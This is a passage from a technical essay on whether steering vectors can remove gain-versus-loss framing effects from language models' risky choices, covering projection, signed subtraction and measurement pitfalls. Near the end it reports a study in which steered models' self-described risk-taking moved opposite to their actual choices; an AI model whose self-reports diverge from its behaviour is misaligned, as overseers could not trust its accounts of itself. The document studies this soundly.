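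The result has exceptions. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 followed meaning more than letters in the test with varied rows and symbols, and on a dataset about whether one sentence implies another. On Social Chemistry 101, a dataset of actions labelled bad, ok or good, the models on average followed meaning more than letters under all five reassignments. The vectors for this dataset came from earlier layers in three of the four models, which may explain some of the contrast, since letter effects grew with depth. On NormBank, the shift that followed meaning was larger than the shift that followed letters halfway through the network, but smaller three-quarters of the way through.

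Balancing the prompts better also helped. When Gao and colleagues averaged vectors built under all six letter assignments, three of the four models followed meaning more than letters, and the fourth, Mistral, followed letters only slightly more. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) had already randomised which letter marked the desired answer for the same reason.

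None of these experiments used gain and loss wording, and their contrast pairs were designed to have different correct answers. A framing pair has no correct answer to encode. But if the gamble were always Plan B, subtracting the frame direction could close the gap between gain and loss choices just by making the model less likely to write "B", and the effect would reverse if the gamble came first.

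### Reading at the description or at the answer

The choice of token determines how much of the upcoming answer gets into the vector. In the language models discussed here, an activation depends only on the text up to and including its own token. An activation at the end of the description, before any question or reply instructions, therefore can't reflect a request for a letter. An activation at the last token before the answer can reflect the whole prompt and the choice the model is about to write. An activation at an answer letter appended to the prompt, as in the original Llama 2 method, also reflects the letter itself. If a researcher appended the letter for the sure option to gain prompts and the letter for the gamble to loss prompts, the vector would combine the frame with a risk direction.

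Gao and colleagues tested the difference by building their NormBank vectors from activations at the end of the scenario, before the list of options. The letter effect fell by 98.3%, from 21.8 percentage points to 0.4, but the effect on meaning also fell, from 1.7 points to 0.7. The earlier vectors did almost nothing, even after the researchers scaled them to the same length as the later ones. The letter effect also stayed near zero when they added the earlier vectors at the end of the scenario instead of just before the answer. Building vectors from earlier activations can therefore remove an unwanted part but leave the vector too weak to be useful.

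A NormBank scenario comes before its options, but a gain or loss frame is in the wording of the options themselves. Even activations taken at the end of the description may therefore partly reflect which plan the model will choose, especially if the prompt opened with "You must choose one of two plans today". Researchers could check by replacing that sentence with an instruction to read the plans and report tomorrow's balance. If the direction stays nearly the same, it probably doesn't depend on preparing a choice.

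Directions extracted at different places can differ greatly even when they serve the same purpose. Braun built vectors for each of 36 behaviours using seven types of prompt, some ending in an answer and some stopping before it. The cosine similarity between vectors for the same behaviour ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, though their average effects were similar. So there may be no single frame direction, and a result for one layer, token and prompt format needs to be retested with others.

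### Why accurate classification proves little

Researchers often check a direction by projecting each activation onto it and testing whether gain prompts and loss prompts fall on different sides of a threshold. Near-perfect accuracy is not strong evidence that the model represents the frame, because any consistent difference in wording can produce a good classifier. A program that searches the text for "lost" would score 100% on the account problems, and the residual stream has to carry information about which words the prompt contains.

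Accuracy on the pairs used to build a classifier means even less. The activations Braun studied have 4,096 dimensions, enough for a flat boundary to almost always separate 1,000 points into two groups, even if the labels are random. In an example from a dataset where steering worked poorly, linear discriminant analysis, which looks for the direction that best separates two groups, completely separated Braun's 500 positive and 500 negative activations.

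Held-out prompts rule out that kind of overfitting, but they don't show that the model uses the information. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) compared "paper" gains and losses, which are still open, with "realised" ones, which are settled. They built a direction from Google's Gemma 3 4B's activations on 756 matched pairs of prompts. The direction separated the two kinds of prompt in held-out examples, including new ones written by a different model, but it failed to explain the model's decisions. Within matched pairs, the size of the difference along the direction correlated at 0.072 with the change in the amount wagered and at 0.001 with the change in stated risk preference.

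Across all prompts, without matching, an activation one standard deviation further along the direction was associated with a wager 84 Swiss francs higher. After Walsh and Barkett controlled for features such as topic and amount, the difference fell to 5 francs and was no longer statistically significant. Steering along the direction did not change the median wager or risk rating at any strength they tried.

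This isn't a direct test of framing, because settling a loss changes a person's situation as well as its description. The steering result is also weaker than it may appear, since strong steering raised the share of outcomes the model classified as realised, rather than paper, only from 14% to 20%. Steering at a single layer may have been too weak to show much about whether the model relies on that information when it gambles.

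A test of a frame classifier is more informative when the classifier can't rely on particular words. Researchers could train it on "kept" and "lost" and test it on "survive" and "perish", or use test prompts whose background sentences balance the gain and loss vocabulary. They could also apply it to stories in which someone loses a key, where a loss-frame label would show that it is detecting words rather than frames.

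### Agreement between pairs

Averaging always produces a vector, even from differences that point in unrelated directions. Braun's main result is that agreement among the differences predicts how well the vector works. For each of 36 datasets about the behaviour and views of AI assistants, he built a vector from 250 pairs and tested it on 500 other prompts. He measured agreement as the average cosine similarity between each difference and the vector. Datasets with higher agreement had larger steering effects and fewer prompts on which steering had the opposite of its intended effect.

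When the differences in a dataset point in different directions, they partly cancel, so their average is shorter than a typical difference. A typical difference was about twice as long as the average vector in the datasets whose vectors steered best, and more than four times as long in those whose vectors steered worst. If all the differences in a dataset had the same length, their average cosine similarity to the average vector would be one divided by this ratio, or about 0.5 in the best datasets and less than 0.25 in the worst. So even the vectors that steered best only roughly matched the differences for individual pairs.

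Steering moved the model away from the intended answer on about a third of all test prompts. The share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets, and 50% is no better than chance. If subtracting a frame direction backfired as often, it could reduce the average frame gap while widening the gap on many individual problems.

Braun also found that steering worked better when the positive and negative activations overlapped less along the steering vector. This is a stricter condition than being separable along some direction, which held even for datasets where steering worked poorly. His evidence is correlational and comes from multiple-choice questions given to one model released in 2023. As he points out, agreement and successful steering may both result from the model having a single coherent direction for the behaviour.

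However, high agreement between the pairs' differences doesn't guarantee that the vector captures the intended property. Some of Braun's prompts began with an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour. The differences from these prompts agreed so closely that, for most datasets, a vector from 10 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one from the full set. Yet these vectors steered no more reliably than those from the other prompts. The instructions probably added the same extra difference to every pair, which raised the agreement without improving the vector.

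Framing pairs built from one template carry the same risk, because "kept" and "lost" recur in all of them. Agreement between directions would be more convincing if they came from groups of pairs that share neither topic nor wording, such as one about money "kept" or "lost" and one about animals that "survive" or "perish". Particular words would be unlikely to explain a high similarity between those two directions, but a general sense of good or bad news still could.

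## Why subtracting one vector from both frames shifts both choices

Suppose that the contrast pairs were flawless and that the frame direction d contained only the frame. By the third premise, removing d should then bring the two choices together, but whether it does depends on the method of removal. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) describes adding a fixed multiple of a vector as the most popular way to steer. For framing, the equivalent is uniform subtraction, which subtracts the same αd from the activations for every prompt. In the simplest model of how activations turn into choices, uniform subtraction can't close the frame gap, however good d is.

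### The same shift in both frames

A language model gives a score, called a logit, to every token it could write next. The log-odds between two tokens are the difference between their logits, and each logit is a weighted sum of the numbers in the final activation, after a rescaling step. So if one token stands for the gamble and another for the sure option, the log-odds of gambling are roughly a weighted sum too:

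log-odds of gambling = w·h + b

h is the activation just before the answer, w holds one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. The product w·h is the sum of each number in h times its weight. The formula is a rougher approximation for activations from earlier layers.

Within one pair, the gap in log-odds is w·(h(loss) − h(gain)), because b is the same in both frames and drops out. Over all the pairs that supplied d, the average gap is w·d. Uniform subtraction changes the two log-odds as follows:

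- Loss wording: w·(h(loss) − αd) + b = [w·h(loss) + b] − α(w·d)
- Gain wording: w·(h(gain) − αd) + b = [w·h(gain) + b] − α(w·d)

Subtracting αd from the activations lowers the gamble score by α(w·d) in both frames, so the difference between the two scores stays the same for every α. If loss wording makes the model gamble more on average, w·d is positive, and subtracting αd with a positive α makes the model gamble less in both frames.

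The subtraction only replaces b, which represents the model's general willingness to gamble in the formula above, with b − α(w·d). *Why Steering Works* (2026) likewise treats a steering vector as equivalent to a change in a layer's bias, the constant that the layer adds regardless of the input. Subtracting even a perfect frame direction from both frames therefore changes the model's general willingness to gamble, which is what a risk direction is supposed to do.

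A better vector won't help. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) studied edits that multiply an activation by a matrix and then add a constant. They proved that such an edit prevents every linear classifier from detecting a concept if and only if it makes the average activation the same for every class, here gain prompts and loss prompts. Only the matrix affects whether the averages become equal. Subtracting the same vector from every activation changes only the constant, so the two averages stay as far apart as they were.

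### How a gap of 61 points becomes 11

Subtracting the same vector from both frames can shrink the gap in probability while leaving the gap in log-odds unchanged. Suppose the model's log-odds of gambling on a problem are −2 under gain wording and +1 under loss wording. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns log-odds of x into a probability, which gives 12% and 73%, a gap of 61 points. If w·d is 3, the same as the log-odds gap on this problem, subtracting d once lowers the log-odds to −5 and −2, and the probabilities to 0.7% and 12%. The probabilities are now about 11 points apart, but the log-odds still differ by 3.

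The frame gap is now 11 points, but the log-odds still differ by 3. The loss prompt has moved to where the gain prompt was, and the gain prompt has moved down by the same amount. The gap in points is smaller only because the same difference in log-odds is a smaller difference in probability near zero. The risk level has fallen from 43% to 6%.

Adding d to both prompts would also narrow the gap, to 25 points, with the model gambling 73% and 98% of the time. For a fixed log-odds gap of 3, the gap in points peaks at 64, when the two gambling rates are equally far above and below 50%, and shrinks as both rates approach 0% or both approach 100%. In a model that started at 0.7% and 12%, adding d would instead widen the gap from 11 points to 61.

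### Evidence that steering adds a constant

Real models sometimes come close to this arithmetic. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, asked Meta's Llama-3.1-8B whether it would say various statements, such as ones typical of a psychopath or a moral nihilist. They put up to 128 example answers in the prompt and steered the model at different strengths with a difference-of-means vector. Their formula for the log-odds of answering in character is a sum:

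log-odds = a × steering strength + b + contribution of the examples

The formula has no term for an interaction between steering and the prompt, so steering adds the same amount whatever examples the prompt contains. The formula's predictions at steering strengths that Bigelow and colleagues left out of the fit correlated at 0.98 with the observed probabilities. If gain and loss wording act like different sets of examples, subtracting the same vector from both frames should shift both choices and leave the log-odds gap between them unchanged.

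However, Bigelow and colleagues studied example answers rather than frames, and they fitted their formula to average behaviour, from which single prompts can differ widely. In the linear model, a vector moves every prompt by the same amount in the same direction, but Braun found that steering moved about a third of test prompts the wrong way. The pattern also broke down at high steering strengths, and steering had no clear effect on some models, such as Microsoft's Phi-4-mini.

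### Subtracting under loss wording and adding under gain wording

To close the gap, an intervention has to treat the two frames differently. *Representation Surgery* (Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) shows that when only one of two classes of text may change, the smallest edit that gives both the same average activation is to shift that class by the difference between the averages. For framing, that means subtracting d, the difference of means, from loss prompts and leaving gain prompts alone.

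Signed subtraction splits the shift between the frames by replacing h with h − d/2 under loss wording and with h + d/2 under gain wording. Each activation moves half as far as a loss prompt's activation does in the one-sided version. The table shows these operations applied to the same problem.

| Operation | Gamble chosen, gain | Gamble chosen, loss | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 73% | 3 |
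| Subtract d from both | 0.7% | 12% | 3 |
| Subtract d from loss prompts only | 12% | 12% | 0 |
| Add d to gain prompts only | 73% | 73% | 0 |
| Subtract d/2 under loss wording, add d/2 under gain wording | 38% | 38% | 0 |

The gap closes completely here because this problem's gap equals the average. A problem with a log-odds gap of 5 would keep a gap of 2, and one with a gap of 1 would end up at −2, meaning the model would gamble more under gain wording than under loss wording.

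Signed subtraction also needs a frame detector to label each prompt before the edit. If the detector is right with probability p in both frames, a share 2(1 − p) of the average log-odds gap remains, so a detector with 90% accuracy leaves a fifth of it. Errors can also widen the gap on individual problems. If the detector mislabels both versions of the example, the gap doubles to 6, and the model gambles 3% of the time under gain wording and 92% under loss wording.

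Many prompts have no correct gain or loss label. "200 people will be saved and 400 will die" contains both frames, and "your balance tomorrow will be $2,100" contains neither. A prompt about an actual debt describes a real loss rather than framing an outcome as one, so subtracting d/2 would change how the model responds to the debt itself. A system that could reliably sort all these cases could probably also restate the problem in complete terms before it reached the model. Zhang and colleagues used that simpler approach and fewer answers changed between frames, so signed subtraction would be worth using only if it did better.

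### Setting both frames to a common value

Projection needs no detector. It moves every activation to the same position c along u, the frame direction scaled to length one:

new h = h − (h·u)u + cu

An activation far from c moves a long way, and one already at c doesn't move. Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) call their version "parameterized steering" in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* and describe it as setting an activation's position instead of pushing it by a fixed amount. Setting the position a second time changes nothing, whereas subtracting the same vector from both frames a second time would shift every choice again.

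Let Δ be the difference h(loss) − h(gain) for one pair. Before projection, the pair's log-odds gap is w·Δ. Afterwards it is:

w·Δ − (Δ·u)(w·u)

The value c cancels because it is the same in both frames. The average of Δ over all pairs is d, so the average gap after projection is w·d − (d·u)(w·u). These two terms are equal because d points along u, so the average gap is zero.

Individual problems can still have gaps. For example, if activations had only two numbers and w = (1, 1), two pairs with differences (3, 1) and (3, −1) would have log-odds gaps of 3 + 1 = 4 and 3 − 1 = 2. The average difference is d = (3, 0), so projection removes the first number and leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), with gaps of 1 and −1. The average gap is zero, but the model still gambles more under loss wording on one problem and now gambles more under gain wording on the other. If the model gambles about half the time,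 a log-odds gap of 1 is about 24 percentage points, as large as the gap DeKay measured in people with the classic wording.

In this example, signed subtraction and projection would give the same result because the frame has the same strength along d in both pairs. Projection does better when the strength varies. If the differences were (5, 1) and (1, −1), d would still be (3, 0) and the gaps would start at 6 and 0. Signed subtraction would change the gaps to 3 and −3, while projection would change them to 1 and −1.

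The leftover differences could be large in practice. Even in the datasets where Braun's vectors steered best, the cosine similarity between a pair's difference and the vector averaged only about 0.5. At that similarity, projection removes a quarter of the difference's squared length and leaves three quarters. How much this matters depends on whether the remaining directions affect the model's choice, which cosine similarity doesn't measure.

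Gaps can also cancel across topics, so that a model remains too bold under loss wording in health problems and too cautious in financial ones. He, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, which studied embeddings of chest X-rays, the lists of numbers an image model produces from them. They used the method from *LEACE* to give patients with and without a chest tube the same average embedding, but a classifier could still tell who had a tube among patients with the same diagnosis. This was partly because chest tubes were much more common with one diagnosis than the other in their data. A set of framing pairs avoids that cause because every problem appears once in each frame, but equal averages overall still don't guarantee equal averages within each topic.

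He and colleagues addressed this by equalising the averages within each diagnosis. For framing, researchers could similarly remove one direction for money problems, another for health problems and so on. But each extra direction they remove leaves the model with less information for making the choice. In the two-number example, removing both (3, 1) and (3, −1) would leave nothing, and the model would give every problem the same odds.

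Even a single projection can remove information the model uses to tell one gamble from another. Two gain-worded problems may lie at different positions along u because one offers a better gamble, and projection erases that difference along with the frame. Signed subtraction would keep the difference because it moves all gain prompts by the same amount, but it handles frames of varying strength less well than projection does.

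Removing k times the component multiplies the average gap by 1 − k. Removing half of it (k = 0.5) halves the average gap. Removing it twice (k = 2) is a reflection, which would turn an average gap of 3 into −3. *MidSteer* (2026) describes reflection as a way to switch a concept for its opposite.

### Choosing the risk level

The common value c doesn't affect the gap, but it strongly affects how often the model gambles. Raising c by 1 raises the log-odds of every prompt by w·u. Projection to a common value therefore closes the average gap and also shifts all the log-odds by the same amount, which depends on the choice of c.

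In the earlier example, suppose w·u is 1, the gain prompt is at 4 along the frame direction, and the loss prompt is at 7. The table shows how often the model would gamble under each wording for different values of c.

| Common value c | How a researcher might arrive at it | Gamble chosen in both frames |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Delete the component | 0.2% |
| 4 | Use the position under gain wording | 12% |
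| 5.5 | Use the halfway point | 38% |
| 5.7 | Keep the original risk level | 43% |
| 7 | Use the position under loss wording | 73% |

Every row satisfies description invariance. Plain projection, with c at zero, makes the model refuse almost every gamble here, so it is not a neutral option even though it adds nothing back. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, make the general point that zero is not a meaningful default, since typical activations are often far from it, and they use the average activation of known examples as a reference point instead. Ogasawara and colleagues vary the target between the two averages, from −1 at one to +1 at the other.

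Keeping the original risk level fits the fourth premise, that the attitude to risk stays unchanged, but may preserve part of the distortion. That level is an average over two frames, and one of them may have caused the whole distortion. If gain wording has no effect and loss wording makes the model take excessive risks, a value of 43% keeps half of that excess in every answer. The halfway point has the same problem.

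Neutral versions of the problems are a better guide. If the neutral prompt is at 4.2, the model would gamble 14% of the time without either frame, and loss wording produces nearly all of the gap. However, "balance tomorrow" might make a model more cautious than another neutral phrase would.

When the options have equal expected outcomes, the right level of risk depends on whose money it is and what that person wants. Someone who cares only about the average outcome would be indifferent, while someone who needs $2,100 for rent has good reason to take the sure amount. Neither the frame direction nor the norm of invariance contains this information about the person.

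### What the linear model leaves out

Most layers of a transformer are nonlinear, so a vector subtracted halfway through the network can affect the two frames differently. For a small α, uniform subtraction reduces the log-odds gap by roughly α times the following difference:

(sensitivity to d under loss wording) − (sensitivity to d under gain wording)

Sensitivity here means how much the log-odds rise for each unit of d added to the activation. In the linear model, both terms equal w·d, so their difference is zero. In a real model, the difference could be positive, which would shrink the gap, or negative, which would widen it.

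This leaves one plausible way for uniform subtraction to work. Suppose a later layer responds to the position along d only above a threshold, which gain prompts just reach and loss prompts exceed by 3. Subtracting d would bring the loss prompts down to the threshold and push the gain prompts below it, where their position has no effect. The log-odds would then be −2 in both frames, and choices under gain wording would not change. Many components of language models have thresholds of this kind, but no result described so far shows that framing works through one. If it does, subtracting d would reduce gambling only under loss wording, whereas the linear model predicts a reduction under both wordings.

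Normalisation is another reason the shift varies. Most current models divide the activation by its size before each main component of a layer and again before the final logits. *Chaos in reason* (2026) shows that a common version of this step also divides any small change to the activation by that size, and removes the part of the change that points along the activation. A vector of length 1 at right angles to an activation turns it by about 5.7 degrees if the activation has length 10, but by only 2.9 degrees if it has length 20. Activations also tend to grow from layer to layer, as Vu and Nguyen (2025) point out in *Angular Steering*, so the same α can be strong in an early layer and weak in a later one. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) traced the poor performance of steering at one layer of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B to the normalisation step at the start of the next layer.

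Rescaling can also undo part of a projection. If two activations both have a component of 6 along the frame direction but have lengths of 10 and 12, dividing by length changes those components to 0.6 and 0.5. Only a common value of zero stays the same after rescaling, and zero may imply an absurd risk level.

Very strong steering closes every gap between gain and loss frames, but only by making the model's output independent of the prompt. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) proved in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* that when the same layer receives an ever larger vector at every token, the model's logits approach values that depend only on the vector. The model then gives the same answer to gain and loss prompts, but also to good and bad gambles. Well before that point, steering makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Their theory implies that this damage grows with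 α² for small α, and their experiments on eleven language models showed the same U-shaped curve around α = 0.

The derivation also considers only one activation, while information about the frame is spread over many. Words such as "lost" affect the activations at their own tokens, and later layers can copy information from those tokens to the end of the prompt. If only the last token is edited, the next layer may therefore restore the frame. Marshall and colleagues edited every token at their chosen layer to prevent this.

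Another problem with editing every token is that wording doesn't affect all tokens equally. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) found that an instruction to be sycophantic changed Llama-3.2-3B's activations strongly at some tokens of its reply and hardly at all at others. If framing works similarly, subtracting the same vector from every token would remove too little from some and push others towards the opposite frame.

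Later layers may also recover the frame from what remains after a projection. Equal averages prevent linear classifiers from separating the frames, but nonlinear ones can still do so. Suppose a feature of the activation were always 0 under gain wording and +1 or −1 equally often under loss wording. Both averages would be 0, but a layer that responded to the feature's absolute value would still separate the frames perfectly. Belrose and colleagues also note that an edit at one layer changes the activations in all later ones, so edits fitted separately on the original model may fail when applied together. They instead fitted the edits in sequence, passing each layer's edited activations to the next layer before fitting the next edit.

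## How to tell restored consistency from a change in risk preference

The fourth premise is that removing the frame direction leaves the model's attitude to risk unchanged. Counting how often a steered model gives the same answer in both frames can make a failed intervention look successful, because the count also rises when the model becomes very cautious or very bold.

### Why agreement between frames misleads

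Suppose a researcher samples one answer under each wording, independently. The answers agree if both are the gamble or both are the sure option. If p is the probability of gambling under gain wording and q the probability under loss wording, then:

agreement = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

In the earlier example, the model gambled 12% of the time under gain wording and 73% under loss wording, so its choices matched across frames 32% of the time. Subtracting the frame direction from both frames lowered the gambling rates to 0.7% and 12%. This raised the match rate to 88%, even though the log-odds gap between frames stayed at 3. A model that ignored the wording and gambled 38% of the time in both frames would make matching choices only 53% of the time.

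The same formula can be written in terms of the risk level r and the frame gap g, both as fractions:

agreement = 1 − 2r(1 − r) − g²/2

Closing the gap between the gain and loss frames raises agreement, but so does moving the risk level towards 0% or 100%. A model that gambles half the time in both frames is perfectly consistent, yet its agreement is only 50%.

Researchers could remove the sampling noise by also asking each question twice in the same wording. The average agreement between repeated answers, minus the agreement between frames, equals g², which is zero for a consistent model. But a change in risk preference can still look like restored consistency. In the example, uniform subtraction reduces g² from 37 percentage points to about 1, because the gap between the probabilities shrinks as they approach zero.

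Always taking the model's most probable answer is even worse. The unsteered model in the example would choose differently in the two frames every time. After uniform subtraction, it would pick the sure option in both frames. The consistent model that gambles 38% of the time would do the same, so both would score 100%.

A model's choices can stay nearly the same across wordings while its probabilities shift substantially. Jev, the decision model that returns probabilities, hardly changed its choices on the 1981 problem, but Imperatrice and colleagues report that its confidence fell from about 90% under gain wording to between 16% and 25% under loss wording. With two options, Jev's confidence is twice the larger probability minus one, so the probability it gave the gamble rose from roughly 5% to 40%. That is a log-odds gap of about 2.5, slightly more than the gap of 2.2 among the students in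 1981.

### Measuring the gap and the risk level separately

Researchers testing steering should therefore report the log-odds gap and the risk level separately. Steering requires access to the model's internals, so they can usually read the probabilities of the two answer letters directly. They should measure the log-odds of choosing the gamble once with it listed first and once with it listed second, then average the two figures. If the model favours the letter A by a fixed amount, that bias raises one figure and lowers the other equally, so it cancels in the average.

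Sampled choices are a poor way to estimate the log-odds gap between gain and loss wordings when one answer is rare. In Chandramouli and Gernand's comparison of the original wordings, GPT-4.1 took the safe option in all 120 gain-worded runs without information cards and in all 120 with four cards. If we treat the runs as alike, zero gambles in 120 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.5%. The log-odds gap was then at least about 4 without cards and at least about 0.5 with four, with no upper limit on either, so these counts can't show whether the gap fell.

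The average of the two log-odds is useful alongside the risk level, because a small change in the risk level may come from closing the gap rather than from a new attitude to risk. In the example, signed subtraction moves loss prompts half a step down and gain prompts half a step up, which leaves the average at −0.5. The share of gambles still falls from 43% to 38%, but only because the curve that converts log-odds into probabilities isn't straight.

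Log-odds can also mislead, because an intervention that makes the model less decisive about everything will shrink every difference in log-odds, including the frame gap. Researchers can detect this by varying the payoffs. In the account problem, they could leave Plan B as a 1-in-4 chance of keeping $8,400 and raise or lower the sure amount in Plan A. The model's indifference point is the sure amount at which it gambles half the time. An indifference point below $2,100, the gamble's average, indicates caution, and a higher one indicates a taste for gambling.

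Suppose that each extra $300 in the sure option lowers the log-odds of gambling by 1. The table applies this to the running example. The gambling rates, agreement and log-odds gap are for a sure amount of $2,100.

| Intervention | Gamble chosen, gain / loss | Agreement | Log-odds gap | Indifference point, gain / loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12% / 73% | 32% | 3 | $1,500 / $2,400 |
| Subtract d from both frames | 0.7% / 12% | 88% | 3 | $600 / $1,500 |
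| Delete the component along d | 0.2% / 0.2% | over 99% | 0 | $300 / $300 |
| Signed subtraction | 38% / 38% | 53% | 0 | $1,950 / $1,950 |
| Halve all log-odds | 27% / 62% | 44% | 1.5 | $1,500 / $2,400 |

Halving all the log-odds halves the frame gap, but the wording still moves the indifference point by $900 because the model has also become half as sensitive to money. Deleting the component produces the highest agreement and reduces the gap to zero, but the resulting model would accept $300 instead of a gamble worth $2,100 on average.

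### A risk direction from the model's own choices

To find out whether a frame direction acts like a risk direction, researchers need a risk direction to compare it with. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, built one for the instruction-tuned version of Google's Gemma 2 9B.

The researchers first mapped the model's preferences through repeated choices between two gambles. Every gamble could pay $0, $50 or $100, and only the probabilities differed. After each choice, the researchers kept the gamble the model chose, replaced the other with a new random one and asked again. They did this for 3,000 choices, shuffling the order each time and giving the model no record of its earlier answers.

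This is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods for sampling from a distribution that nobody can write down directly. Suppose each gamble z has an attractiveness π(z), and the model prefers a new gamble z′ to the current one with this probability:

π(z′) / [π(z) + π(z′)]

Over a long run, each kind of gamble then appears in the sequence in proportion to its attractiveness. So if the model's choices at least roughly follow the rule, counting the gambles it kept shows its preferences.

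Zhu and colleagues then showed the model each gamble on its own, asked for one word describing how appealing it was, and recorded the residual stream. They predicted each gamble's attractiveness from these activations using Lasso regression, a linear regression that sets many weights to zero. They then scaled the regression weights to length one and used them as the steering vector.

Two other vectors served as comparisons. One came from the same regression, but with the map replaced by certainty equivalents, obtained by asking the model for the highest price it would pay to play each gamble. The other was the difference between the mean activations for 20 words associated with risk, such as "danger" and "volatility", and 19 associated with safety.

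They tested all three vectors on four choices from the research behind prospect theory:

| Gamble | Sure option | Gamble's average |
|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning $4,000 | Win $3,000 | Win $3,200 |
| 5% chance of winning $100 | Win $5 | Win $5 |
| 80% chance of losing $4,000 | Lose $3,000 | Lose $3,200 |
| 5% chance of losing $100 | Lose $5 | Lose $5 |

People tend to take the sure option for likely gains and unlikely losses, and to gamble on unlikely gains and likely losses. The researchers added each vector at every token, with multipliers from −900 to +900, and read the probabilities of the answers "A" and "B". They measured success as the probability of choosing the gamble at +900 minus the probability at −900, averaged over the four choices.

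The vector from risk and safety words had little effect, even at its best layer. Both vectors from the regressions worked much better. A positive multiplier made the model more willing to gamble, and a negative one made it less willing. These vectors worked best at layer 39, near the end of the network.

None of this tests description invariance, because the gains and losses are different outcomes rather than different descriptions of the same outcome. The measure of success averages over gains and losses, so it can't show whether the vectors changed how differently the model treats the two. A shift towards gambling isn't an improvement in general either, because gambling gives a better average result than the sure option for the likely gain but a worse one for the likely loss.

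The risk word list includes "loss" and the safety word list includes "gain", so the word-based vector was partly a gain-loss direction. Its weak effect suggests that a vector built from a frame's vocabulary may have little influence on choices. However, the lists contained many other words, and the model processed each word on its own, not as part of a decision problem.

The evidence for the regression vectors also has gaps. Zhu and colleagues picked the best layer using the same four choices on which they reported the results, and they describe no comparison with random vectors of the same length. Showing that opposite multipliers have opposite effects doesn't replace that comparison, because in the linear model of the previous section, any vector that isn't at right angles to w raises the log-odds with one sign of the multiplier and lowers them with the other. The smaller Gemma 2 2B chose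 the gamble every time, and none of the vectors noticeably changed its choices. Here too, log-odds might have revealed a shift that the choices didn't show.

A more recent experiment included the missing controls. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) compared nine ways of building a risk direction in four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They tested the directions on two psychological tasks, in which a player decides how many cards to turn over or how far to inflate a balloon, and each further step risks a loss that wipes out the winnings. They counted an effect only if it differed from the average effect of random vectors by more than 3.5 times the spread of the random vectors' effects.

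Vectors built from a model's own choices passed that test in all 16 combinations of method, model and task. Vectors built from descriptions of a risk-taking person or personality passed in none of 40, although they usually changed how the model rated itself on questionnaires. So Zhu and colleagues were probably right to start from choices. But the own-choice vectors kept only 7% of their effect when Kocielnik and colleagues moved them from one task to the other. A "risk direction" may therefore reflect how a model plays one game more than its general attitude to risk. A fair comparison with a frame direction needs a risk direction built from choices on neutrally worded versions of the same kind of problem.

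The questionnaire results are also a reason not to ask a steered model whether it has become more cautious or what its indifference point is, and to estimate that point from its choices instead. Kocielnik and colleagues combined a vector that changed behaviour with one that changed self-description in the opposite direction. Reported and actual risk-taking then moved in opposite directions in 69% to 89% of cases, depending on the model.

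### Comparing the frame direction with a risk direction

The simplest comparison is the cosine similarity between the two vectors. Unrelated directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a similarity within a few hundredths of zero, so a value of 0.3 would be much larger than expected by chance. Even then, 91% of each vector's squared length would be perpendicular to the other vector.

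The similarity between two vectors, whether low or high, doesn't establish how subtracting them affects choices. Suppose again that activations have two numbers and that w = (1, 1). A frame direction of (3, 0) and a risk direction of (0, 3) are at right angles, yet subtracting either one lowers the log-odds of gambling by 3 in both frames. Kocielnik and colleagues found something similar in real models. Directions from task instructions and from the model's own choices both changed risk-taking, and they kept 92% of their effect on average after the researchers removed their shared component.

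Comparing what the vectors change is more informative. Researchers could scale the vectors to produce the same change in risk level on neutral problems, then compare the log-odds gaps and the indifference points in the two frames. If the frame direction has the same effects as the risk direction on all these measures, it is working as a risk direction, whatever their cosine similarity. If it closes the gap when the risk direction doesn't, its effect is specific to framing.

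Another option is to remove the risk direction from the frame direction d before steering. If r̂ is the unit-length risk direction, the cleaned vector is d − (d·r̂)r̂. Kocielnik and colleagues used this kind of removal to check for superficial cues, such as words about large quantities. Afterwards, their task-instruction vectors kept 32% of their behavioural effect and their own-choice vectors kept 74%. If the cleaned frame vector closes the gap as well as the original did, its effect probably doesn't depend on that risk direction, though it may still contain other risk directions.

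### A complete test

The main test problems should be the held-out equivalent pairs, with several sure amounts for each. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) steered choices between pairs of tasks and ran every pair in both orders. A framing test should also present its options in both orders. Precision depends on the number of scenarios, because repeated runs of one scenario share its peculiarities. If log-odds gaps vary between scenarios with a standard deviation of 1, the average over 100 scenarios has a standard error of 0.1.

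Researchers should also decide beforehand how small a gap counts as closed. A gap may fail to differ significantly from zero just because the sample is small. It is better to require that the gap's whole confidence interval lie within a stated range, such as ±0.3 in log-odds, which would be $90 in the example above. Researchers should report the average absolute gap alongside the average gap, because positive and negative gaps can cancel in the latter.

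Researchers should run each problem's neutral version with and without steering, because steering may shift the neutral answers even if the gain and loss answers look right. Zhang and colleagues collected neutral, gain and loss answers for each decision and analysed the 6,644 sets in which all three were valid. They then repeated the gain-loss comparison on all 6,658 valid pairs to check that excluding incomplete sets had not distorted the result. This check matters more under steering, which can make a model refuse or ramble in one frame but not the other.

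Choices with real gains and losses test whether the intervention has removed too much. For example, the model might start with a $10,000 account and choose between adding $3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of adding $4,000. A second problem would replace "adding" with "removing". The steered model should still report the right final balances, and its choices in the two problems should differ about as much as they did before steering. If that difference vanishes along with the frame gap, the intervention has probably affected how the model handles outcomes as well as descriptions.

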